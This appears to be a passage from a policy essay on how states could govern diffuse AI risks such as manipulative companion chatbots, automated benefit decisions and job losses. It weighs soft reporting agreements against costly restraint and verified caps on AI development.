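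False security is a minor worry when a country benefits from complying alone. Hathaway's concern about human rights treaties still applies, since a government might sign a promise about human agency, publish flattering figures and face less pressure to reform. The original worry, that an unverifiable commitment binds only honest countries, also applies to expensive measures. A country that taxed AI heavily while its neighbours did not could lose companies and income to them.

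### Harm at home and restraint that costs money

These answers divide diffuse risks into two groups. Harm from companion chatbots and careless decisions about benefits falls mainly on a country's own people, so the human rights model suits these risks. Governments would report, experts and campaigners would challenge the reports, and auditors would visit where the written evidence was weak. Egel and Vaynman recommend agreements among many states when they broadly agree on a problem, its risks are spread widely and compliance demands little of them. Protecting children from manipulative chatbots fits that description well, at least if governments can agree on what manipulation is.

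Other measures resemble emissions cuts, because adopting them puts a country at a disadvantage unless others do the same. They include heavy taxes on AI revenue, limits on replacing workers, and human control over economic or military decisions where speed helps. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if only some countries adopt them, the strongest economies may be those whose people have the least power.

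Experience with the Paris Agreement suggests that review alone would not persuade governments to pay much. There would probably need to be some penalty for free-riding, such as a tariff or a tax on foreign AI services. Governments would still seldom need arms inspectors, since outsiders can look up a tax rate in the law and compare revenue with company accounts. Secret military uses are the main exception.

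Zwetsloot and Dafoe set a higher standard for international norms, arguing that states need a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to set the limit, technical means of monitoring it, and the political means to punish violations. This is close to the verifiability precondition. It is a fair standard for restraint that puts a country at a disadvantage, but too strict for a promise that benefits a country even if no other country keeps it. For most diffuse risks, governments have not yet agreed on a definition or a limit, so better monitoring technology would not help them much.

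### Should limits on development come first?

The best argument for putting verified limits first is that rivalry makes states likely to break any softer promise. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to hand over defence, regulation and economic planning to AI because those that keep humans in charge could fall behind. They think limits on the use of AI will mostly be stopgaps, since the more value a rule sacrifices, the more people gain by evading it. On this view, a government in an AI race is unlikely to protect entry-level jobs, because doing so could put it behind its rivals.

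A verified cap on development would reduce the pressure at its source, because neither side would have to fear the other's next model. It would also give researchers time. Brynjolfsson's team needed almost three years of data to document one change in employment, and companies released several generations of models in that period. If AI stopped improving for a few years, statisticians might be able to measure its effects before those effects changed again. Scher and colleagues want a halt mainly to prevent superintelligence, but they also expect it to help with mass unemployment.

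However, their draft deliberately preserves access to current AI applications. Existing models can keep a lonely child company, do some of a trainee's work and screen benefit claims. Kulveit and colleagues say that people could lose influence without any single great advance in AI.

AI use would also keep spreading under a cap. Genre and Parpais report that, according to a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 companies in early 2026, two-thirds of French companies with at least 20 employees were already using generative AI, mainly in support functions. The companies expected larger productivity gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment. Much of that could happen with the models they already have. Companies that could no longer compete by buying a better model might also try harder to automate with the old one.

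The case for limits first is therefore strong for military decisions and for burdensome measures that governments avoid because they fear falling behind. It is weak for children's chatbots, where the pressure comes mostly from companies competing for attention, and a cap agreed by the United States and China would not change what those companies sell today. Waiting for verifiable limits would also delay action for children who use chatbots now. Harack and colleagues thought that regulating computation in data centres would become verifiable only after five years of serious effort.

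Governments can negotiate over diffuse AI risks and over chips at the same time. Health and education ministries could review chatbots without taking many people away from the chip talks. Competition for political attention is a more serious problem, because a government under pressure to act on AI might offer an easy reporting agreement instead of a difficult limit.

### Whether soft review leads anywhere

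Nobody can observe what governments would have agreed to without a weak commitment, so it is hard to tell whether weak commitments usually displace stronger ones. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged reports for decades and still have no inspections. But OECD reviews came before Britain's stricter bribery law, and AI companies had voluntary safety frameworks before California made them compulsory. Scientists also spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and their work gave negotiators much of what they needed for the test ban's monitoring system.

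In the more successful cases, the early work produced something a later rule could use, such as a tested instrument or a standard document. For diffuse AI risks, the equivalent would be an agreed way to measure children's dependence or officials' attention. A review that only collected descriptions of national policies would do very little to prepare for a later rule and could give governments an excuse to do nothing more.

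The early choice of measures matters because it can be hard to reverse. Jedlička gives the example of Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute between railway companies over the width of their tracks. A poor measure of human agency could last in the same way. If governments measured it by how often officials overrule AI, agencies might tell staff to reject a few trivial recommendations each week to raise that rate.

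The parties could commit to revising the measures every few years and agree in advance which results would trigger negotiations on a binding rule. For example, talks could begin if officials in several countries missed more than half of the planted errors in two successive reviews.
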